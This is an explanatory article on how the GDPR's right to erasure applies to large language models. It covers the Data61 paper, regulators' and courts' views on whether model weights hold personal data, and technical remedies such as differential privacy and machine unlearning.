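# The right to be forgotten in large language models: the CSIRO Data61 analysis and what followed

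## The right to erasure and the Data61 paper's argument

The right to be forgotten is a person's right under European data protection law to have an organisation delete information about them. It grew out of a 2014 court case about a search engine and is now in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a medical history, a home address or a mention in an old newspaper.

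In July 2023, some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, seven researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's science agency CSIRO, posted a preprint on how this right applies to large language models. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman et al., 2023) concludes that the companies that train such models are bound by the right, that the models make it hard to honour, and that no available technique fully solves the problem. The researchers posted a fourth version in June 2024 and then published the paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. It is a conceptual analysis illustrated with a few ChatGPT conversations in which names are masked. The researchers did not test how often a model gives out personal data or how well any remedy works, so their conclusions depend on their reading of the law and their description of the technology.

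### Google Spain

Mario Costeja González, a Spanish national, found that a Google search for his name led to two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* from early 1998 with a notice of a property auction connected with his social security debts. In March 2010 he complained to the Spanish data protection agency about both the newspaper and Google, arguing that the debt proceedings had ended years before and no longer mattered to anyone. The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notice on a ministry's order to attract bidders. It upheld the complaint against Google, and Google went to court. Zhang and colleagues write that "both authorities rejected the request", which misses that the same true notice could lawfully stay in the newspaper but had to be removed from the search results.

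In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), Google argued that it could not be the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, because it neither knew of nor controlled the names on other people's pages. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that a search engine collects, stores, organises and discloses what it finds, and that the operator is the controller for that activity because it decides why and how to do it, even if someone else wrote the page.

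The judges then weighed the interests and found that the operator's economic interest alone could not justify so serious an intrusion. The person's rights also generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the information by searching for that person's name, though a role in public life can reverse this. The person need not show any harm, and even accurate, lawfully published information can become irrelevant with time (sixteen years in this case). The remedy only removes the links from the search results for the person's name, and the page itself stays online.

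### Article 17 and its time limit

The GDPR turned this into a right against controllers in general. Under Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a controller must erase a person's data on any of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or processed them;
- the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal ground;
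- the person objects and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds, or the person objects to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires the erasure;
- the controller collected the data in offering online services to a child.

Someone whose name a developer scraped from the web never gave consent, so they cannot withdraw it. The grounds for erasure most likely to help them are objection to the processing and unlawful processing.

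The right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. Zhang and colleagues count four exceptions, but there are five, as listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's plain-language guide, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The miscount does not affect their argument. It matters more that the research exception applies only to the extent that erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

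Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The one-month limit comes from Article 12 (European Union, 2016), which gives controllers a month from receiving a request to tell the person what action they have taken. They can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, provided they explain the delay within the first month. A controller that refuses a request must give its reasons within the same month. Zhang and colleagues treat a month as the usual reading of "undue delay", while granting that Article 17 does not specify it. Strictly, the month is a deadline for reporting back, but a developer that must report its action within three months at most would still find it hard to comply by promising to retrain next year.

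### How a model comes to hold personal data, or to invent them

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Zhang and colleagues report that 60% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that half of the data for Google's PaLM came from social media conversations. During training, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word in a passage. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to make that word slightly more probable. After many repetitions, developers tune the model further using people's judgements of its answers. The finished model runs on its weights alone, without the original text.

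Memorisation is the retention of training content in a form that someone can later extract. It results from the way models are trained. No general rule of language predicts the digits of a telephone number after a person's name, so a model can get better at predicting that passage only if its weights favour those exact digits. Developers try to remove personal data from their training sets, but Zhang and colleagues point out that some can remain.

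The same procedure produces hallucinations when the training text contains little about a subject. If a user asks where an obscure person was born, the model still produces a probable next word, such as the name of a town. The result is fluent but false, and the false claim may not appear anywhere in the training data.

A model can reveal memorised information about a person, or hallucinate about them, without being asked about them. In one of the paper's demonstrations, ChatGPT was asked to format a text about one person and added a paragraph about someone else, whom the prompt had never mentioned. The paper describes this as both memorisation and hallucination. The demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often.

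The agency's publicity for the paper blurred the point. A researcher whom CSIRO quoted in its own article said that language models "don't have the ability to store specific personal data or documents". They have no file on anyone that an engineer could open and delete, which is presumably what the researcher meant. But if they could not retain specific personal data in any form, half of the paper's problem would disappear. (Whether weights that can yield such data are themselves personal data in law is a separate dispute.)

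### The comparison with search engines

Because the right to be forgotten began with a search engine, Zhang and colleagues compare language models with search engines. Both draw on pages that software has collected from the web, and people use both to find information. The two products were already merging in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing included a language model and Google's Bard included web search. They mention three differences but list only two. The first is that a search engine indexes and ranks pages, while a model predicts words, and the relations between those words may not match any fact in the sources. The second is that people type keywords into a search engine but hold a conversation with a chatbot, in which they refine their requests and often reveal a good deal about themselves.

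The difference that matters for erasure is between an index and a set of weights. With a search engine, either the publisher can take the page down, which leaves the engine nothing to link to, or the operator can delist the link and leave the page up. Delisting works at scale. Google processed 3,231,694 requests in the five years after the ruling, according to company figures cited by Zhang and colleagues.

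Neither deletion nor delisting works on a trained model. Deleting a record from the training set doesn't change the existing weights and helps only at the next training run, which can take months. The Data61 paper gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which was in training from December 2022 to February 2023. There is also no entry to delist, because each weight reflects the whole collection of text.

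This describes a model on its own, but most people now use a model within a product that also has filters, stored chats and live web search. The law has begun to address these wider systems. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that a service counts as a search engine under that law if its searches can reach "in principle, all websites", and that the new obligations apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users.

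The comparison with search engines applies almost literally to that function, because a system that fetches live pages can leave one out, just as Google can. The designation does not help with information stored in the model's weights. It also comes from a different statute with its own definitions, so it does not determine who is a controller under the GDPR.

### Are developers controllers?

Zhang and colleagues argue that LLM developers, like search engines, do not share the legitimate interests of the publishers whose pages they crawl. Developers use the text for a different purpose, to train models and run a chatbot service, and that use has its own consequences. The paper bases developers' legal duty on this difference, concluding that "organizations training LLMs should be considered data controllers."

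The conclusion looks right, but the reasoning is odd. In *Google Spain*, the difference in interests came up late, when the European Court of Justice explained why a person might succeed against the search engine but fail against the newspaper. The court had already found Google to be a controller on the simpler ground that it determined the purposes and means of its own processing. A developer chooses what to crawl, what to filter out and what to train for, so it is the controller of the collection and the training whether or not its product resembles a search engine. It also cannot rely on the argument that it collected names indiscriminately along with everything else, because Google made that argument and lost.

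The analogy does help describe the harm. The judges worried that anyone who typed in a name would get a structured overview of that person's life, assembled from information that would otherwise have stayed scattered. A chatbot can also write that profile in prose, and may include invented details.

The judgment gives little support to a developer who might argue that removing one person from a trained model is beyond its capabilities. It does say that the operator must comply "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities", but the judges were writing about an operator that plainly could delist. Excusing a controller because it built something it cannot correct would also be hard to reconcile with the judgment's aim of "effective and complete protection".

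The research exception might also seem to apply, because in 2023 OpenAI labelled ChatGPT a "research preview" and Google presented Bard as an experiment. Zhang and colleagues answer that a label does not change a product's commercial nature, and that a person's erasure request can outweigh even a real research interest.

The Data61 paper's point about the research label is well supported. The exception depends on how erasure would affect the research, and losing one private individual's data would hardly impair a public chatbot. A developer could argue that erasure requires retraining, at an expense that would cripple the project, but only a project that really is research could use that argument.

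They also write that the balancing of interests allows legitimate interests "to be overridden by the requests of data subjects", but a request only starts the balancing. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object, for reasons related to their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, rights and freedoms. A private person with a long-settled debt should usually win, while a minister who wants a scandal forgotten may well lose. The paper's own demonstration of a blocked answer uses famous scandals. Some grounds for erasure, such as unlawful processing, don't require this balancing, though the exceptions in Article 17 still apply to them.

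### Three kinds of data

The requests a person can make depend on where their data are. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a user's chat history from data in the model, which they divide into memorised and hallucinated data.

Chat history can include personal details such as a user's illnesses, but it is easy to erase because the service keeps conversations as ordinary records that it can find and delete. The Data61 paper says that a company must have consent before it collects chats and trains on them. This overstates the GDPR, which recognises other legal grounds. If a company relies on its legitimate interests, for example, a user would object instead of withdrawing consent. The timing of the request matters more than the legal ground, because once a company has trained on a conversation, deleting the record does not remove whatever the weights have retained.

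Memorised data, unlike hallucinated data, come from a passage in the training set that the developer can remove before the next training run. Zhang and colleagues call memorised data accurate and hallucinated data inaccurate, but the web contains many false statements about people, and a model can memorise those word for word, so it is safer to distinguish the two by origin than by truth. Readers often cannot tell whether an output is memorised or hallucinated, and Zhang and colleagues found that asking the chatbot is an unreliable way to check.

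Hallucinated data are the hardest to handle. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, and Article 16 also gives that person a right to have it corrected, but the developer has no source passage to delete. Zhang and colleagues judged it impossible to eliminate hallucination from language models, and warned that trying to remove one false statement might introduce others.

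## Whether an erasure request reaches the model itself

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a trained model can contain personal data, so a person's rights of access, correction and erasure extend to its weights. A year after their preprint, a German regulator rejected that assumption. If the regulator is right, a developer can refuse to alter its model because the model contains no personal data, and the difficulty of removing data from weights has little legal relevance.

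### The Hamburg commissioner's argument

The regulator set out its view in July 2024 in a discussion paper, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The commissioner is a supervisory authority, one of the public bodies that enforce the GDPR. The paper separates the model from the system around it and defends three theses:

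- Storing a language model is not processing of personal data, because the model contains none. A system that uses the model must still comply with the GDPR, especially in its output.
- People cannot exercise their GDPR rights against the model itself. They can demand access, correction or erasure for the system's input and output.
- Developers must comply with the GDPR when they train on personal data, but a violation at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

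The argument that a model contains no personal data starts from tokens, the fragments of text that a language model works with. Software splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop, and replaces each fragment with a number. No fragment is about a particular person, and the same fragments occur in unrelated words. "Ogen" is also in *personenbezogen* ("personal", as in "personal data"), and "gel" can begin *gelb* ("yellow") as well as *gelogen*. Training sets numerical relationships between the fragments. In some contexts, for example, "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make *Mühe* ("effort"). The Hamburg commissioner considers these relationships to reflect patterns in the language and to carry no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

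The commissioner contrasts tokens with what the European Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or something that belongs to them. Denmark's data protection authority had reached the same conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregate results.

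Researchers had already extracted training data from models, but the commissioner argued that this did not show that the models contained personal data. Under the European court's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. An extraction attack takes expertise. The attacker also needs the original training data, which developers rarely publish, to confirm that the output is memorised and not produced by chance. Breaking through a developer's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany. One research team had estimated the cost of an attack at $200, but the commissioner objected that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

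### What memorisation does to that argument

The token argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A text file is a series of numbers that stand for letters, and no single letter is about anyone. The information about Mia Müller lies in the order of the letters. The commissioner could reply that a file records this order, while a model records only general tendencies and composes something new from them. That is a fair description of most model output, but not of memorised passages. If a model's weights strongly favour the exact digits of a telephone number after a person's name, they fix the order about as firmly as a file does. The commissioner grants that the relationships between tokens depend on context, and a person's name can be that context.

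Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue the opposite, that some models are themselves personal data. They cite estimates that language models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training data word for word. Larger models memorise more, and text that appears often in the training data is more likely to stay in the weights.

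They make four objections to the Hamburg view. The format of information does not matter under the GDPR: a JPEG file can be personal data although nobody can read its bytes. A model also differs from a statistical report, because a user can enter a person's name and get information about that person. Data need not be accurate to be personal. Their last objection is an experiment with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". The researchers then edited the weights so that it answered "Macron", and they take this as proof that the weights held the information. (A differently worded question still produced "Trump".)

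The experiment is convincing for a president, whose name appears very often in the training text, but it is much weaker evidence about someone mentioned once on a single village website. Nolte and colleagues chose a public figure to avoid exposing anybody, and they maintain that their argument works for any person, but they also say that memorisation depends on repetition. The evidence refutes the general claim that language models store no personal data, though it does not show that a given model has retained data about everyone in its training set.

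The claim about disproportionate effort is also weak when the request goes to the developer. The legal test counts the means available to the controller as well as to outsiders, and the developer has both the expertise and the training data. The person who complains doesn't need to attack the model either, since they have often already seen the output in reply to an ordinary question. The commissioner's reasoning is more persuasive for a small company that runs someone else's model and cannot inspect what it was trained on.

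### The European Data Protection Board's test

The Irish supervisory authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where supervisory authorities agree common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* of 17 December 2024. It considers that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer did not design the model to supply it.

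Under the opinion, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data was used to train it: that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. An internal model that only employees can use may need less protection than one anybody can download. The developer must document its claim of anonymity, for instance with tests against known attacks, though passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

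The opinion's central sentence is that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", meaning that some are anonymous and some are not. Nolte and colleagues read it as implying that most models are personal data, which goes further than the Board did. Their conclusion is probably right for general chatbots, because for a model to count as anonymous, the risk must be insignificant for every person, including one whose details appeared on hundreds of pages. If a developer cannot support its claim of anonymity, the authority may also find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

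The EDPB also disagrees with Hamburg about businesses that use another developer's model. If the model retains personal data, the business should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too. The earlier violation stops mattering only if the developer has made the model anonymous.

A supervisory authority that finds a violation can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. It may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would correct the violation. No authority is likely to order the deletion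 of a major commercial model over one person's telephone number. But feasibility is a factor in choosing the remedy, so a developer gains little by citing the cost of retraining as proof that the weights hold no personal data.

The opinion is less helpful to someone making a single request. The Board confirms that people can ask for the deletion of unlawfully processed data under Article 17, but it does not explain how a developer should delete data from a trained model. Unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The opinion mentions it mainly as one of the voluntary safeguards that can help a developer justify its processing. For example, a developer might let people report memorised data along with the prompt that produces it, then reproduce the problem and try an unlearning technique. France's data protection authority, the CNIL,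 has gone further in its guidance on remedies.

### Memorised songs and pictures

Courts have since examined what a model contains, but in copyright cases. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA had argued ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple queries. The judges found reproductions both in the chatbot's output and in the model itself. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised content were "often close to 100%".

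OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). By then the same Munich court had also ruled against Suno, a music generator, over six well-known works. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the judges again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction and refused to apply the exception that allows copying for text and data mining.

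The English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion on 4 November 2025, in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, summarises the evidence as showing that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion never contained or stored infringing copies. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty later obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

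The European Court of Justice may settle the copyright question for the EU in *Like Company v Google*. The court must consider, among other things, whether training a language model on protected material is an act of reproduction, according to the European IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026). The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records the finding that chatbots' real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights, and lists the case as under deliberation.

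The law firm Simmons & Simmons sides with Hamburg in *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), written on the day of the OpenAI ruling, before the full reasons were available. Its lawyers criticize the Munich judges' comparison of a model with an MP3 file, arguing that an MP3 file always decodes to the same result while a model only generates probable text. That difference is very small when the probability of each token is close to 100%. The lawyers also rely on the Getty ruling, but findings about one image generator cannot show that language models never store text.

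The Munich findings weaken the Hamburg commissioner's factual claims, since the judges found that the model contained the lyrics and that simple prompts were enough to extract them. The ruling's legal reasoning applies only partly to data protection, because copyright protects a particular expression, while the GDPR protects information about a person however it is worded. A model that discloses somebody's diagnosis in a new sentence may not copy anyone's text, so a developer could win the copyright case and still have personal data in its weights. Popular lyrics are also repeated all over the web, so their presence in a model is poor evidence that it has kept a private person's address.

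### Invented statements

In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and that a general warning about possible mistakes did not excuse the violation.

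The legal definition of personal data leaves little room for a developer to object that an invented sentence is only a likely sequence of words and contains no information about anybody. The European Court of Justice has held that the definition includes subjective information as well as objective facts. A murder accusation attached to a man's name and home town relates to him whether or not it is true. Even the Hamburg commissioner agrees about the output, giving the example of a person who enters their name into a chatbot and gets false information back. That person can demand correction and, where applicable, erasure.

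The disagreement is again about the weights. After one false answer is deleted from a chat log, the model can still give the same answer to the next person who asks, so a right to erase output is of little use unless it also covers future output.

It is harder to say what would be erased from the model. On 1 April 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt about a deceased professor of medicinal chemistry in two conversations. The answers differed, and both contained errors about the professor's publications and date of death. (The GDPR does not protect people who have died, but ChatGPT can make the same kinds of errors about living people.) When the errors vary like this, the commissioner's description of output as newly created text seems right, and there is no particular statement to remove.

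The position is different if the model repeats the same accusation over many attempts and in reply to differently worded questions, because its weights then have a stable tendency to produce it. The EDPB expressly includes "inaccurate (because statistically inferred)" personal data among what people may be able to extract from a model. Its anonymity test concerns people whose data were in the training set, and the correct details in ChatGPT's answer suggest that the Norwegian man was one of them. Nolte and colleagues propose prompting a model repeatedly under varied conditions to answer access requests, which could also distinguish a passing error from a persistent one.

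German law on personal reputation offers less help. In its case against OpenAI, GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to real songwriters. The Munich judges dismissed this complaint because the hallucinated changes did not seriously infringe the songwriters' professional and public standing (MME, 2026). An invented murder conviction is far more serious than altered lyrics, and in any case the GDPR's right to correction does not depend on serious harm.

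### Consent, legitimate interest and proposed Article 88c

Zhang and colleagues wrote that training on users' chats required consent. The EDPB has since accepted that legitimate interest can be enough, and it gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify. The developer must show that the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. It must also show that it needs the personal data, that it has no less intrusive way to reach its aim, and that people's own interests do not override the developer's.

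For chats, much depends on what users can reasonably expect. They may expect a chatbot to use what they write to adapt its answers to them, but not to improve the product for other customers. According to the Board, mentioning the second use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users can reasonably expect it.

The researchers' case for requiring consent is stronger in their example of people who consult ChatGPT about their health. Article 9 of the GDPR treats health data as a special category, so a company that processes them needs one of the exceptions listed there as well as an ordinary legal ground. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interest, and a company that wants to train on medical conversations may have few options besides consent.

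In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The article would codify the broader acceptance of legitimate interest, allowing companies to rely on it to develop and operate AI unless other EU or national law expressly requires consent or people's own interests prevail. Companies would have to limit the data they use, guard against disclosure of data left in the model, and give people an unconditional right to object. The safeguard against disclosure makes sense only if models can retain personal data, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view.

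The unconditional right to object would matter most for erasure, because people would no longer have to give reasons and developers could no longer refuse on compelling grounds. But the proposal includes no method for removing the data from weights a developer has already trained.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. In April the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposed Article 88c, which cannot become law without its agreement. Developers can already invoke legitimate interest under the existing Article 6. Without Article 88c, people keep only the ordinary right to object.

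## What each technical option removes, and what it leaves

Zhang and colleagues sort the candidate methods for handling personal data in a model's weights into three groups. The first limits what a model can learn during training, and the second repairs the model afterwards. The third, which they call "band-aid" approaches, leaves the model alone and changes only what users see. They model the last two groups on the remedies for search engines. Repairing a model corresponds to taking down the source page, and applying a band-aid corresponds to delisting the link.

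### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

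Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be all the models that complete Mia Müller's name with her telephone number. If ε is 1, training with her record is at most about 2.7 times as likely to produce such a model as training without it, plus a very small allowance, δ. To meet this limit, the training program calculates how each passage would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total.

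The limit applies to a single record, but a person may appear in many. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) gives the general bound for someone in k records, which replaces e^ε with e^(kε). With ε = 1 and k = 10, the factor grows from 2.7 to about 22,000, and δ grows about 12,800-fold. If the chance of getting Mia Müller's number from the model is one in a billion without her ten records, the guarantee allows a chance of about one in 45,000 with them, before adding the δ term.

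That is a worst case, and the true risk may be far lower. Chua and colleagues point to tighter bounds for the usual training method, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) also describes generic conversions as loose. But a person's protection still weakens with every extra record, and some people have far more records than others. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two records and the most prolific had 5,049.

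A developer can instead treat everything one user wrote as a single unit and cap that user's total influence on the model. This suits chat logs, where each message belongs to an account, much better than the web, where other people write much of what is online about any given person. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) examines this difficulty. A cap per author would not have protected Mario Costeja González, because a newspaper published the information about his debts.

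In 2023 Zhang and colleagues called differential privacy "a promising solution for preventing privacy issues in LLMs", citing work by Yue and colleagues on synthetic text. In the 2024 version of their paper, they doubted it. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives some support to both views. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately.

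The resulting model was much weaker, roughly as capable as ordinary ones from five years earlier. It answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The guarantee is also weaker for repeated documents, because the training mix could include the same document up to seven times and each copy counted as a separate record. Under the general bound, seven copies raise the factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

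Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection that stood in for Google's own training data. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, and an ordinary Gemma 2 model completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. So differential privacy reduces memorisation of repeated text, but someone whose address is on dozens of pages can't rely on it.

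Differential privacy also makes models hallucinate more. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 49.4% for a Gemma 2 model that had the same training data but twice the parameters. In other models that they fine-tuned themselves, the noise spread probability over more candidate words, which can make wrong ones more likely. A developer might therefore receive fewer requests about memorised data and more about hallucinations.

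Differential privacy doesn't carry out an erasure request either. It limits each record's influence in advance but never brings it to zero. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that zero influence would require ε = 0, which would prevent the model from learning at all. Applying differential privacy only during later fine-tuning doesn't remove what the model has already memorised. The guarantee is more useful as evidence that a model meets the EDPB's anonymity test, although it applies to individual records, while the test covers every person in the training data, including those with many records.

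### Exact unlearning

Retraining from scratch without a document removes its influence completely. Exact unlearning aims for the same result with less computation. Zhang and colleagues' main example is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a method developed by Bourtoule and colleagues.

Suppose a developer randomly divides 1,000,000 documents into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. Within each shard, it adds the documents in 50 slices of 1,000 and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before each new slice. When a user asks a question, all 20 models answer and the system returns the majority answer.

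To delete one document, the developer finds its shard, returns to the checkpoint from before its slice, and retrains that one model from there. The other 19 models were not trained on the document. At most 49,999 documents go through training again, instead of 999,999. Each stage repeats the earlier slices along with the new one, so the late stages are the longest, which limits the time slicing saves. If every stage makes the same number of passes, deleting a document in the last slice takes about 4% of the shard's training time, but deleting a randomly placed one takes about two-thirds on average.

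Sharding's advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 0.95, so 50 deletions all miss it with probability 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. On average, 50 deletions therefore touch about 18.5 of the 20 shards. Deleting one person's ten documents would touch about eight. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helps only when there are fewer than three requests per shard, which here means fewer than 60 requests. Google received about 1,770 delisting requests a day in the five years after *Google Spain*, and at that rate 50 requests arrive in about 40 minutes.

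Splitting the data can also reduce accuracy. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points, but any personal data in that starting model would lie outside the shards.

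A developer can speed SISA up by grouping the records of people who are more likely to request deletion, such as those in a particular country, so that fewer models need retraining. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may make the results less fair, and several of the Data61 researchers had studied such side effects in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023). They also cite Koch and Soll, who found that SISA performs worse on minority classes. If a developer spreads a small group's records over 20 shards, each model is trained on very few of them. If the records are all in one shard, the other 19 models can outvote the only one trained on them.

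Voting is also a poor fit for a chatbot. It works when models choose between labels such as "cat" and "dog", but 20 models that each write a letter produce 20 different letters. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) faced this problem when it used SISA to generate data, and pooled the output of all the models. A developer could average the models' probabilities for each next word, but would have to run 20 models for every word, each trained on a twentieth of the text. The developer must also choose the shards before training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, rates sharding as impractical for a model already in use.

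*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) proposes keeping a single model and recording its training instead. The developer logs the order of the documents, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment, and saves checkpoints. To delete a document, the developer returns to a checkpoint saved before the document was first used and repeats the rest of the run with a blank in its place. In a test on a short additional training run of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replayed weights exactly matched those of a separate reference run.

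The replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, so it saved almost no time. The earliest deleted document determines where the replay starts. With m deletions at random points, the developer must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half for one deletion and 95% for 20. The method also requires logs from the beginning of the run, which rules it out for most existing models.

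Even a perfect replay removes only the listed documents. If a telephone number also appears on a page that nobody reported, the new model can learn it from there. Zhang and colleagues knew of no industrial use of any unlearning method, and the cost of the exact methods is enough to explain this.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights without repeating the training. One type estimates a record's influence. Ideally, training ends at the weights θ that give the lowest total error on the training data. Removing a record z shifts this lowest point slightly, and one step of Newton's method estimates the new position:

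θ′ ≈ θ + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the direction in which the model's error on the record rises fastest, and H describes how the error on the remaining data curves around θ. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so a developer can only approximate it. Large models also rarely finish training at an exact minimum. One such method, by Guo and colleagues, leaves a small residue of the record's influence and masks it with noise. Bourtoule and colleagues judge it effective for simple models such as linear regression.

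In another type, the developer saves the change that each batch of text makes to the weights, then subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the person's data. Zhang and colleagues cite *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, by Graves and colleagues, as an example. Subtraction does not undo the removed batches' effect on later updates, which started from weights those batches had already changed. It also discards whatever the model learned from the other documents in those batches.

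*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach that continues the training with two goals, to make the passages to be forgotten less probable and to preserve performance on the rest. If the first goal dominates, the result is over-unlearning, which Zhang and colleagues warn can significantly damage the model. Passages about a local doctor share most of their words with passages about medicine, the town and other people of the same name, so an adjustment aimed at the doctor can spoil answers about all of them.

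If the adjustment is too weak or too narrow, the information may only seem to be gone. Abdullah X cites 2025 work by Jiacheng Du and colleagues, who showed that unlearning can leave substantial privacy leakage, and by a team led by Xu, who showed that apparently forgotten behaviour can sometimes return quickly. Fast recovery suggests that the method suppressed the information but left much of it in the weights. Xu and colleagues also distinguish suppression from removal in their survey, where neither a refusal to answer nor a change in the weights is enough to establish removal.

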